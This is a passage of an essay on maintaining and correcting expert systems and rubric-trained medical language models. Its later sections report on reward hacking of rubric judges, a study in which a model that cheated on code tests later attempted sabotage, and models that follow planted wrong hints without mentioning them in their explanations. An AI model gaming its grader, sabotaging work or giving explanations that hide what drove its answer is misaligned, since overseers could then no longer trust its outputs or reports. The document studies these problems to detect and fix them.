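| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, with dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the later scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science without any extra judging. But the model still got worse after its peak. In science, it lost 16 points by step 600 with dropout, compared with 22 without. Training on all the criteria and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600. Dropout is therefore more useful for limiting the loss from stopping too late than as a replacement for stopping.

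The medical gains may also be partly luck. The largest was 3 points, when the model with four billion parameters went from 23.2 to 26.2 with dropout. This was one of the few settings the team ran twice, and the other run with dropout scored 23.1, which is no gain. The 7-point gain in science is more than twice the difference between those two runs, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If training drops each of two such criteria independently with a probability of one half, at least one remains three quarters of the time and still rewards the same sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This raised the largest model's later scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. These gains are small compared with the differences between repeated runs, but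 grouping raised scores for all three model sizes in both fields.

### Changing the criteria

None of these remedies adds criteria that the rubric's author left out. Somebody has to look at what the model is doing and write them, a step that Rezaei and colleagues automated during training.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a similar process into the training of a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's answers to a question, along with the model's search results, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful things that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and others penalise bad habits that have begun to appear. For example, the model could raise its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a new criterion can penalise this. The program then discards any criterion on which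 all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which scores vary most.

Without the new criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The process therefore helps somewhat, but Shao and colleagues compared benchmark scores, not how often the model exploited its grader. The extra points could have come from the rewards for useful content as easily as from the penalties. A result from Yang and colleagues also raises a doubt about favouring the criteria that separate answers most. When they gave such criteria extra weight within a fixed rubric, the later medical score was 27.0, slightly below the 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect that the model is often learning to exploit these same criteria. The difference is small enough to be chance, and DR Tulu also keeps replacing its criteria, which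 may prevent the problem.

Developers can also write penalties in advance for tricks they expect. *AdvancedIF* (2025) added such criteria when training models to follow complicated instructions. Without them, the model produced overlong answers, or answers with irrelevant additions that misled the judge into giving a high score. Its answers were more coherent and relevant once these criteria were added. The evidence is a qualitative comparison, with no count of how often each happened.

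The same project tested stricter scoring, in which an answer gets a point only if it meets every criterion. A model trained this way scored 58.1 on average, against 53.6 for one that received partial credit. On the warfarin rubric, strict scoring would stop good content from making up for dangerous advice. But when a question is so hard that none of the model's answers meets every criterion, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

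Changing how a penalty enters the formula may not change what the model learns. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) sets out a score that deducts points for a fault but gives none for avoiding it. An off-topic answer to the warfarin question would score 0 under this formula and 0.33 under the usual one. But if training compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, the model learns the same thing from both formulas, because an answer with the dangerous advice ends up 5 points behind one without it, whether it loses those points or fails to gain them. To change what the model learns, the expert has to make the penalty larger or add penalties for other faults.

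Finding those other faults before training is the aim of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*. Their method puts a rubric through several rounds of attack and repair:

1. One language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but is bad in some way the rubric doesn't cover.
2. The judge model checks that the answer really does get full marks, and another model checks that the fault is real and serious.
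3. A further model revises the rubric, and the judge model confirms that the bad answer now loses points.
4. A reviewing model checks that the revision hasn't spoiled the other criteria.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covered only the capital, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a criterion about the continent. An attacker would quite likely find the naproxen answer in the same way.

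The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had drafted directly picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, the best competing method 74.0 per cent, and the repaired rubrics 77.1 per cent. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an actual answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. R1's experts had also needed to see an actual mistake.

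Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, and they kept their advantage when the tests corrected for length and formatting. The paper offers this as indirect evidence that the models were hacking less, but it didn't measure hacking during training. The method also relies on language models to recognise a bad answer, so it will miss any fault that they all overlook. A physician could instead try to write a harmful answer that gets full marks. Half an hour of this would probably reveal more about a rubric than half an hour of rereading it.

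### From cheating to other misconduct

Reward hacking can lower the quality of answers and can also lead to other harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, a model that had learned to cheat on tests of its code later attempted sabotage.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the link between reward exploitation and misalignment. In its experiments, misalignment rose clearly at about the point where a model began to exploit its reward, and models that never learned to do so showed no such rise. The effect seems to depend on what the cheating implies, because when the training instructions presented the exploit as acceptable, models that used it behaved about as well afterwards as those that had never cheated. The same was true of the insecure code written for a security class.

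*Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on artificial documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when the questioner argued against it, but it still became misaligned once it learned to hack.

The effect is weaker in some experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks. The model showed some undesirable behaviour but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The internal pattern that the team calls a toxic persona did become more active, which they suggest could serve as an early warning. If so, a developer who only reads the model's answers could miss the warning.

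The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments both involved cheating on code, which is hard to mistake for honest work. Padding a medical answer with disclaimers is a much milder fault, and neither experiment tested whether this kind of habit spreads to other behaviour. A company could test this on its own model by saving a version every 25 training steps or so. If testers later find from the logs that the model began exploiting the judge at step 300, they can ask the version saved just before then and the final version the same unrelated questions, and compare the answers.

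## Can a reviewer find the cause of an error and repair it?

Suppose a system recommends ibuprofen to a patient who takes warfarin, and a doctor notices the mistake. To prevent a repeat, a reviewer has to see which steps led to the recommendation, judge whether there was a good reason for each, and change the faulty one without spoiling answers that were right. A system can make some of these tasks easy and others hard. MYCIN, for example, was very good at showing its steps but much worse at giving reasons for them. People often call expert systems transparent and language models opaque, but those labels don't distinguish between these tasks.

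### WHY and HOW

In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught meningitis in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints rule 545, separating what it has already established from what it still has to establish. It has established that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial, that the stained sample showed no organisms, that the patient has not had neurosurgery, and that the patient is more than ten days old. If the infection also began in hospital, then under the rule these facts together are evidence for E. coli (with a strength of 0.75, where 1 is certainty) and for three other bacteria.

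The doctor can then question any of these facts by typing HOW and its number. For the patient's age, MYCIN shows that the doctor entered 34 in answer to question 2. For the claim that the infection is bacterial, it lists seven rules and the strength of the evidence from each. If the doctor types WHY in response to a question about burns, the program prints a rule connecting burns with the bacterium Pseudomonas. If the doctor types WHY again, it moves up a level and prints the rule for choosing a treatment, which needs a list of likely organisms.

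MYCIN builds these replies from the rules that its interpreter has used or is trying to use, so they accurately record the consultation. The printout of a medical rule also names its author, so a reviewer knows whom to ask about it.

### One missing rule, three errors

TEIRESIAS, the program that let a doctor correct MYCIN's rules, used the same kind of record to track down faults. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a session about a patient with bacteria in the blood. MYCIN has named two likely culprits, E. coli and Pseudomonas. The correction goes like this:

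1. The expert rejects the conclusion. Pseudomonas should not be on the list, and Klebsiella and Proteus should.
2. TEIRESIAS prints rule 184, which produced Pseudomonas. The rule covers rod-shaped bacteria with certain laboratory properties, but only when MYCIN doesn't know which family they belong to. The expert approves the rule but says MYCIN should have known the family, Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS finds two rules that could have identified that family, and marks the condition that stopped each one. One rule, for example, required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.
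4. The expert types a new rule in English. If the patient has a primary bacteremia and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence for that family. TEIRESIAS misreads this as four conditions, and the expert puts it right.
5. TEIRESIAS points out that most similar rules also mention where the organism entered the body, and offers to add this. The expert agrees, which limits the rule to organisms that entered through the gut.
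6. TEIRESIAS asks for a written reason, stores it with the rule, and runs the case again.

The new rule removed all three errors. Once MYCIN had determined the family, rule 184 no longer applied, and MYCIN named Klebsiella and Proteus using another existing rule that required the family.

Davis planted the fault in this demonstration by deleting a rule, which he chose because restoring it would show many of the program's features. He then acted as the expert himself. The session therefore doesn't show how often a working doctor could trace a real error. TEIRESIAS also reran only the one patient's case, so it didn't check whether the new rule worsened MYCIN's advice on other patients who met the rule's three conditions.

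### Why young children shouldn't have tetracycline

Davis recorded with the new rule that MYCIN had failed to work out the family, which let rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion. A later reader would learn from this why he added the rule, but not why bacteria that enter the blood from the gut are likely to belong to that family.

William Clancey, also at Stanford, found the same gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so a student who asked for an explanation would get only the age limit and the prohibition.

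A doctor who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children is there to prevent stained teeth can also judge when to break it. If a seven-year-old had a life-threatening infection and tetracycline was the only drug likely to work, treating the infection would matter far more than avoiding stained teeth. The rule doesn't include its reason, so someone who has only the rule can't tell whether it prevents stained teeth or, say, kidney failure.

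The rules also didn't record why their authors had arranged them as they did. Rule 535 treats alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria, but only if the patient is over 17. The age limit stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, because that is unlikely. Someone revising the rule could easily mistake the limit for a fact about the bacteria. Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify.

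MYCIN did have a place to record the reasons for its rules. In the typescript, rule 280 counts a patient's race as evidence against one fungal cause of meningitis, and includes a one-sentence justification and a reference to a 1976 journal article. A reviewer who doubts the rule can look up the article. But somebody had to supply these notes, and Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or took a long time to come up with a tentative reason.

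R1's rules became hard to follow because people kept adding to them. McDermott writes that building a program piece by piece is probably unavoidable in this kind of work, but tends to make it convoluted and harder for a maintainer to understand. The rewrite that cut R1 from about 750 rules to 500 took about four person-months, longer than the original prototype, and McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite. Digital's new maintainers also needed about three months to become proficient in the language the rules were written in.

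R1 was still easy to extend. Later in 1980, the developers added a second way of handling incomplete orders, and then the ability to follow a particular customer's requirements. Neither addition required much change to the existing rules.

### The model's own explanation

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't include the reason, which is the drug's effect on their teeth. A current language model can explain this to a student who asks, because it has learned from medical writing. So the model, usually considered the opaque system, is better at giving reasons than MYCIN, usually considered the transparent one. But the model's explanation, unlike MYCIN's, is not a record of what produced its answer.

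Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can look a lot like a MYCIN trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The written steps must be enough to determine the answer, and the model must use them. A model that goes straight from the question to the answer may write a convincing argument that had no effect on the answer.

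*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions. After each model explained its answer, the researchers took one step of the explanation at a time, blanked out the information in the question that it relied on, and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. This is fairly weak evidence that the explanations don't reflect how the models reached their answers, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings and can still be justified without one of them.

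In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, they added a line to each question naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. A reviewer reading an explanation that left out the hint would find a medical argument for the wrong answer, and might try to correct the model's medical knowledge when the cause was the added line.

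Models seem to mention hints more often in the working they write before an answer than in the answer itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword analysis that found acknowledgements of a hint in 87.5 per cent of the working texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. A company that wants to investigate errors should therefore keep the working, even if users never see it. But the working isn't a complete record. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

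Training on rubrics could make this worse. If a criterion gives points for explaining a recommendation, the model will learn to write explanations that the judge model accepts, whether or not they describe how it reached the recommendation.

### Finding the step that mattered

Reviewers can test how much each written step affected the result. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then repeated this with the next step included. If the model reached its original answer much more often, the added step mattered.

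In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change the probability that it would reach its final answer, which was correct. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Yet the two sentences look equally important to a reader.

Judge models that read the reasoning to pick out the important steps did much worse than the measurements would have allowed. A model trained for the task still did poorly on reasoning that led to correct answers, but did reasonably well when the answer was wrong. The latter result is encouraging because someone investigating an error usually starts from a wrong answer.

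The pattern of mistakes may explain part of this. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and answered wrongly, its eventual answer was already more likely than not at the first step in only 12.4 per cent of responses. Most of the errors developed as it wrote. But in 59 per cent of wrong responses, the wrong answer became more likely gradually, with no single step accounting for most of the rise. In those cases a reviewer can't point to one faulty step the way Davis did.

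These were small models working mainly on mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers match. The method also takes a lot of computation, since testing 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations. That might be worth doing after a model gives dangerous medical advice, but not for every complaint.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Much of a language model's computation happens in its neurons, small units that each turn many numbers into one. Researchers used to think that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which would make them nearly useless to a reviewer.

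In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of them in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

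In a stricter test, the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

Anthropic's results from November also support the idea that neurons are readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. But a neuron can do different things at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

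Even if a reviewer can read individual neurons, a whole answer involves too many to follow in practice. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a forum post by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A 200-token answer from the largest model would therefore involve about 57 million neuron outputs. R1, by comparison, configured an order in about a thousand rule applications. A reviewer looking into one mistake wouldn't need all 57 million outputs, but would need a tool to select the relevant ones.

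Some tools already do this kind of selection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for detecting concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. This method might reveal a hint that the written explanation leaves out.

It is probably most useful to compare an expert-tuned model with the same model before tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this kind of comparison neuron by neuron on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find them. A company that tunes an open-weight model has both versions and could do the same, but a customer who uses a model only through a provider's service usually can't see its neurons.

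### Changing one behaviour

Suppose the reviewer has confirmed that the model tends to recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin. With a rule base, even a small repair could have wide effects, as when Davis's one rule changed three conclusions, but a person could trace those effects by reading the rules. Each way of repairing a model either makes the effects harder to trace or leaves the original fault in place.

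One option is to change the criteria and train the model again. The model has no equivalent of HOW to trace the bad advice to the rubric that encouraged it. There may be no such rubric, since the model could have learned the advice before any expert was involved. The developers can still search the rubrics for mentions of painkillers, correct any that reward the advice, and add prompts where the right answer depends on noticing the warfarin.

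A modest amount of retraining can be enough to repair an error. Song, Shi and Zhao used it to get models to decline unsolvable problems again. Those models also became more willing to decline factual questions. That side effect was welcome, but others might not be. For example, a model that has learned to warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin might start warning healthy adults against ibuprofen too. Testers therefore need to try cases close to the error, as well as unrelated questions to catch wider changes.

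Developers can also edit the model directly. In tests by Shone and Dunlap, steering a model's behaviour through individual neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. But changing a fact is harder than changing a general tendency. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, which generally represented related concepts. Editing a fact about warfarin could therefore affect the model's answers about other blood thinners, and switching off the "John" neuron to stop a model discussing the password cracker might also make it less accurate about who wrote the Gospel.

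Removing knowledge is even less reliable. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, a process called unlearning. Most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that certain inputs switch on. If a hospital used such a method to remove an outdated dose, the model might pass every test and then give the old dose when a question is worded differently.

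The easiest repair is to add an instruction, such as "check for blood thinners before recommending a painkiller". The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues suggests how much a single line in the prompt can change a model's answers. ChatGPT scored 92 per cent without a hint and 100 per cent with a correct one. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74 per cent of the time, so it scored at most 26 per cent. An operator's instruction isn't quite the same as a hint about one question, but the result suggests that a badly worded instruction could override medical knowledge the model has, and that the model's explanations might not mention the instruction.

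A rule written in ordinary code has some of the advantages of MYCIN's rules. For example, a rule might block any answer that recommends ibuprofen when the patient's record lists warfarin. A reviewer can read the rule, see exactly when it applied, and delete it without altering the model. But the model still tends to recommend ibuprofen to these patients, and that advice will get through whenever the code fails to detect the ibuprofen or the warfarin.

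It is also easy to keep adding instructions and coded rules. A company that adds an instruction or rule in response to every complaint will eventually have a collection that nobody fully understands, and somebody will have to do for it what McDermott's team did for R1. That will be easier if whoever added each one wrote down the reason for it.

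## What does it take to keep a system correct as its field changes?

A system can become wrong without anyone making a mistake, because a manufacturer releases a new circuit board or a medical body revises its advice. Digital faced this problem constantly, since R1 dealt with the company's own product list.

### Twelve rules a day

XCON, Digital's production version of R1, had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. XCON had 772 rules in June 1980 and grew by fewer than 800 a year on average after that, so most of the changes must have been to existing rules.

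XCON probably got about one order in four wrong in late 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, says that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders, had reached an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The notes don't explain how anyone estimated the savings. If the accuracy figure is roughly right, Digital's staff made the program much more reliable while its subject kept changing.

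Maintaining XCON was not easy. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) looks back on a decade of building XCON and related systems, and cites earlier papers titled *Four years in the trenches* and *Taming of R1*. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said the program was getting harder and harder to change.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace much of the difficulty of maintaining expert systems to rules whose purpose nobody had specified clearly. R1's multiplexer rule, for example, makes the program check for panel space before it commits any slots, but that purpose isn't written in the rule. The rule runs before a more general one only because it has more conditions. A maintainer who removed a condition that looked unnecessary could change which rule ran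 first, and the program might then put the board in without checking the panel.

In response, Digital's developers began rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. They also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, because the whole had become too complex for one person. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues describe this division in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, a 1993 paper about a similar system at AT&T. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could judge its potential but not how it held up over years of use. Even a much better language could only make each change easier, because the number of changes depended on how often Digital changed its computers.

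### A rule that nobody touched

The Hubble Space Telescope project had a smaller rule base, but it soon had to maintain it without the person who wrote it. One part of the project's proposal system turned an astronomer's description of observations into the detailed parameters needed to schedule them. It went into operation in December 1985, and eight months later the project handed it to a member of the software group who had previously had little to do with it, as Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) report in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*.

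The original developer had grouped the rules by purpose. For example, all the rules for merging exposures were in one file. This helped the new maintainer write another merging rule, because there were several to copy, but it didn't help them find out what else the new rule would affect.

Suppose one rule adds a note to working memory that two exposures could be merged, and two other rules depend on such notes. The maintainer then adds a fourth rule that deletes the note if the first exposure only serves to find the target. In those cases, the two dependent rules may no longer apply, even though their text hasn't changed. Somebody who looks only at the new rule has no reason to think of them.

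Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed linking each rule to every rule whose conditions match something the first rule writes. Before adding the deleting rule, the maintainer could use these links to find every rule that uses the note. The links show which rules a change could affect on some set of data, so many of the rules they flag would not be affected when the system processes a particular proposal. The team had designed this tool but not yet built it.

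One measure of how tangled a rule base is helps to explain XCON's trouble. With $n$ rules there are at most $n^2$ links, and the measure is the share of these that exist, $r$. The average rule then has $rn$ links to other rules. If $r$ is one in a thousand, a change to one rule could directly affect 0.8 others on average in a base of 772 rules, and 6.2 in a base of 6,200. A rule base can therefore become harder to change as it grows, with each change affecting eight times as many rules in this example, even if its rules are no more tangled than before. Dividing the rules into modules helps only if it reduces $r$, by keeping most of the links inside a module.

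### When the developers don't set the schedule

AT&T's system, PROSE, configured telephone switching and transmission equipment. Some of the products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, but Wright and colleagues saw a bigger problem in the developers' lack of control over when the changes came. If a new product had not been added to PROSE by the day it went on sale, nobody could use PROSE to order it. Part of the remedy was organisational, and required the product designers to warn the developers early.

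Before PROSE, AT&T's official product information was in engineering drawings that many staff couldn't read. People copied it into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which went out of date separately. PROSE kept one description of each product. The sales staff, the engineers and the clerks who checked customers' own orders all used it, so a correction had to be made only once.

PROSE also described the products themselves, whereas R1's rules described steps to take. For example, two kinds of circuit board shared the seven slots on one type of shelf, so PROSE had a rule that the number of boards of one kind could be at most seven minus the number of the other. If AT&T brought out an eight-slot version, a maintainer would presumably only have to change the seven to an eight. PROSE's language could also detect many contradictions before anybody ran the program, and product experts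 could follow the descriptions with a little help.

Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE, describe these advantages but don't measure them. They report that factory specifications for one product used to take 7 to 14 days and that PROSE could deliver them at the push of a button. That gain came from automating the orders, and it doesn't show how much work maintaining PROSE took.

### Keeping a correction with its case

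The thyroid program that Compton and Jansen maintained, GARVAN-ES1, had a more stable subject. It used about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses to add comments to hormone test results, which helped family doctors interpret them. From 1984 it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Even so, there was always one more essential change to make, according to a 1989 report by Compton and colleagues cited in *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999). Compton and Jansen concluded that maintaining an expert system for years is even harder than building one.

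Some upkeep, then, has nothing to do with changes in the field. Experts go on discovering what they forgot to say, and a correction for one patient can spoil the answer for another. Compton and Jansen designed ripple-down rules to prevent the second problem. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from the thyroid data. The numbers stand for diagnoses:

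- If two measures of thyroid hormone are low, the diagnosis is 32.
  - Except that if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high, the diagnosis is 11.
    - Except that if the patient's record is marked "sick", the diagnosis is 15.

The last line was the correction. The program had given a new patient diagnosis 11, and the expert said it should be 15. The program had kept the record of the patient for whom the TSH rule was written, and it listed three differences between the two patients. The expert chose the one that seemed to matter, which was that only the new patient was marked sick. The earlier patient therefore still gets diagnosis 11. The exception can't affect patients whose TSH is normal either, because the program checks it only after applying the TSH rule.

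An expert can do this without knowing the rest of the rule base. When Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, it needed about 550 simpler rules, and they could add ten rules an hour instead of two a day. Some of that speed may have come from rebuilding a system whose right answers were already known, but the method also worked well later. PEIRS, a program for interpreting a wider range of laboratory tests, went into routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800 while in use. According to Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, an expert added all of these rules without a programmer's help. Menzies, who worked at the same university as Compton, says that maintaining a system of 2,000 such rules took a few minutes a day.

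The guarantee covers only the stored cases. The system might have correctly given diagnosis 11 to another sick patient with high TSH whose record nobody kept, and it will now give that patient diagnosis 15. Compton, Preston and colleagues say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this guarantee is not total validation.

Ripple-down rules also handle forgotten exceptions much better than changes in the field, because they preserve old answers, and a change in the field makes some of those answers wrong. In the usual version, the expert never edits or deletes a rule and can't add one that changes the answer to a stored case. If specialists redefined diagnosis 11, somebody would have to correct the stored cases and then add an exception wherever the program could still reach the old conclusion. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives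 a small example of this extra work. A program with five rules names an animal, and its owner wants it to give the type of animal too, such as mammal or amphibian. In the simplest form of the method, the owner has to add a new rule to override each existing one, which brings the total to ten.

Menzies adds that the method doesn't maintain the terms the rules use. Separate software determines whether a patient's TSH counts as high. If the laboratory adopts a new test with a different normal range, every rule that mentions high TSH changes meaning, even though nobody has edited the rules.

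Compton and colleagues also tried to make a program signal when it needed maintenance. It recorded the values it had seen for each path through the rules and warned the expert if a new case had a value outside them. In an early trial, which rebuilt 600 rules by hand, it flagged every error, but the expert also had to check many cases that turned out to be fine. In larger tests with simulated experts, it caught many errors but not all. This is a sensible way to find unfamiliar patients, but it would not detect a new guideline, because that changes the right answer for the same kinds of patients.

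### One guideline, thousands of rubrics

Suppose regulators approve a new painkiller, and a new guideline recommends it instead of paracetamol for people on warfarin. A maintainer of a rule base would find the rules that recommend paracetamol, change them, and check which other rules were affected. Developers of an expert-tuned model would have to find the affected criteria, retrain the model, and test it.

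A search for "paracetamol" misses criteria that say "acetaminophen". It also misses a criterion such as "the answer recommends a safe painkiller". That criterion is still correct as written, but a judge model trained before the guideline came out may still give the points to answers that recommend paracetamol. The developers would also have to update the judge model or tell it which painkillers now count as safe.

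At a minute per criterion, one physician working full-time would need about 20 weeks to read the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, and seven and a half years to read the roughly 900,000 medical criteria in RubricHub. If each criterion came with the name and edition of the guideline behind it, as some of MYCIN's rules came with a journal reference, a program could quickly list every criterion that relied on the old edition. The source has to be recorded when the criterion is written. That is hardly possible when a language model drafts criteria from the question alone, because nobody knows what the model drew on.

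Correcting the rubric doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the correction, because a criterion has an effect only if some of the model's answers to a prompt meet it and others don't. Suppose the model recommends paracetamol in nearly every answer and has never heard of the new drug. The warfarin rubric gives 3 points for naming paracetamol, and an expert could change this in several ways:

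| Change to the rubric | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Delete the 3 points for paracetamol | Nothing discourages the old advice, so the model probably keeps giving it |
| Give 3 points for naming the new drug | None, because no answer names it |
| Take off 3 points for recommending paracetamol | The model learns to stop, if some of its answers already leave paracetamol out |

Deleting a rule from XCON stopped the program from applying it, but deleting a criterion leaves the model with whatever it has already learned. Adding knowledge is harder still. An XCON rule about a new board worked as soon as somebody typed it in, whereas a new criterion can reward only answers that the model produces. If one answer in a hundred names a new drug, a group of 16 answers has about a 15 per cent chance of including the name at least once. If the drug is newer than the text the model learned from, the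 chance is close to zero. The developers would first have to train the model on worked examples that mention the drug, or put information about it in the prompts.

The computation needed for training also limits how often developers can do it. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, one run involved about a million answers. With about 30 criteria per answer, the judge model would make about 30 million decisions. No developer would repeat that 12 times a day. A company could run a short update on only the affected prompts, or collect several months of changes and train on them together. The short update takes less computation but may have side effects, and waiting means the model gives outdated advice in the meantime.

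### Testing the update

An expert who adds an exception to a ripple-down system needs to consider only the cases that used to reach the corrected rule. Training a model does not confine a change in this way. When Song, Shi and Zhao taught models to decline unsolvable mathematics problems, the models also began to decline more factual questions. Developers who update a model on painkillers therefore need to test it on the whole medical field and on unrelated questions.

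A company can still store cases as a ripple-down system does. It could keep every complaint that turned out to be justified, with the correct answer, and test each new version of the model on all of them. Unlike a ripple-down system, the model may fail some cases it used to get right, but the company will know which ones.

The overall score could easily hide such failures. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 test questions and the new one passes 905. The new version may have gained 5 correct answers and lost none, or gained 45 and lost 40. Testers have to compare the two versions question by question to tell which happened. They should also run the old version twice, because a model that picks words partly at random will change some of its verdicts without any training.

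The test may also be out of date. Under the old warfarin rubric, an otherwise perfect answer that recommends the new drug scores 12/15 = 0.80, and one that recommends paracetamol scores 1.00. If the company corrects its training criteria but not its test, the update will look like a step backwards, and somebody may well reverse it. This problem is worse with public benchmarks, because a company can't correct those on its own, and it can't compare scores from a corrected copy with anybody else's.

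### When the base model is withdrawn

XCON's developers could decide when to rewrite it, but OpenAI's customers had to replace their tuned versions of o4-mini by 23 October 2026, whether or not their fields had changed.

A company in this position keeps its prompts, rubrics and tests, because none of them depend on a particular model. This is an advantage over the 1980s, when Digital had to write a successor to XCON in RIME, since a rubric in ordinary English needs no translation. But the company loses everything the old model learned from the rubrics and has to pay for the training again.

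The old rubrics may also teach the new model less, because a better base model will meet more of the criteria in every answer from the start. Skalnes and colleagues similarly found that drafted criteria did little to improve a strong model's answers. The new model will also have faults of its own that nobody has written criteria for, since experts often think of a criterion only after seeing the mistake. Before paying for training, a company would benefit from scoring the new model on the old rubrics and having experts read some of the answers that get full marks. It may find that the model needs different training or no further training.

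If the provider also withdraws the judge model, the company has to switch judges. Judge models differ enough in accuracy that the switch could raise or lower a model's score even if its answers stayed the same. The company can separate the effect of the new judge from the effect of the new model by having the new judge score the old model's saved answers. It has to collect those answers before the old model shuts down.

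### Letting the model read the guideline

It seems developers could avoid much of this work by having the model look up the current guideline each time it answers. They would replace one document, and the next user would get the new advice, as with an edited rule in R1. This also works for the new painkiller, because the model can look up a drug that wasn't in its training data.

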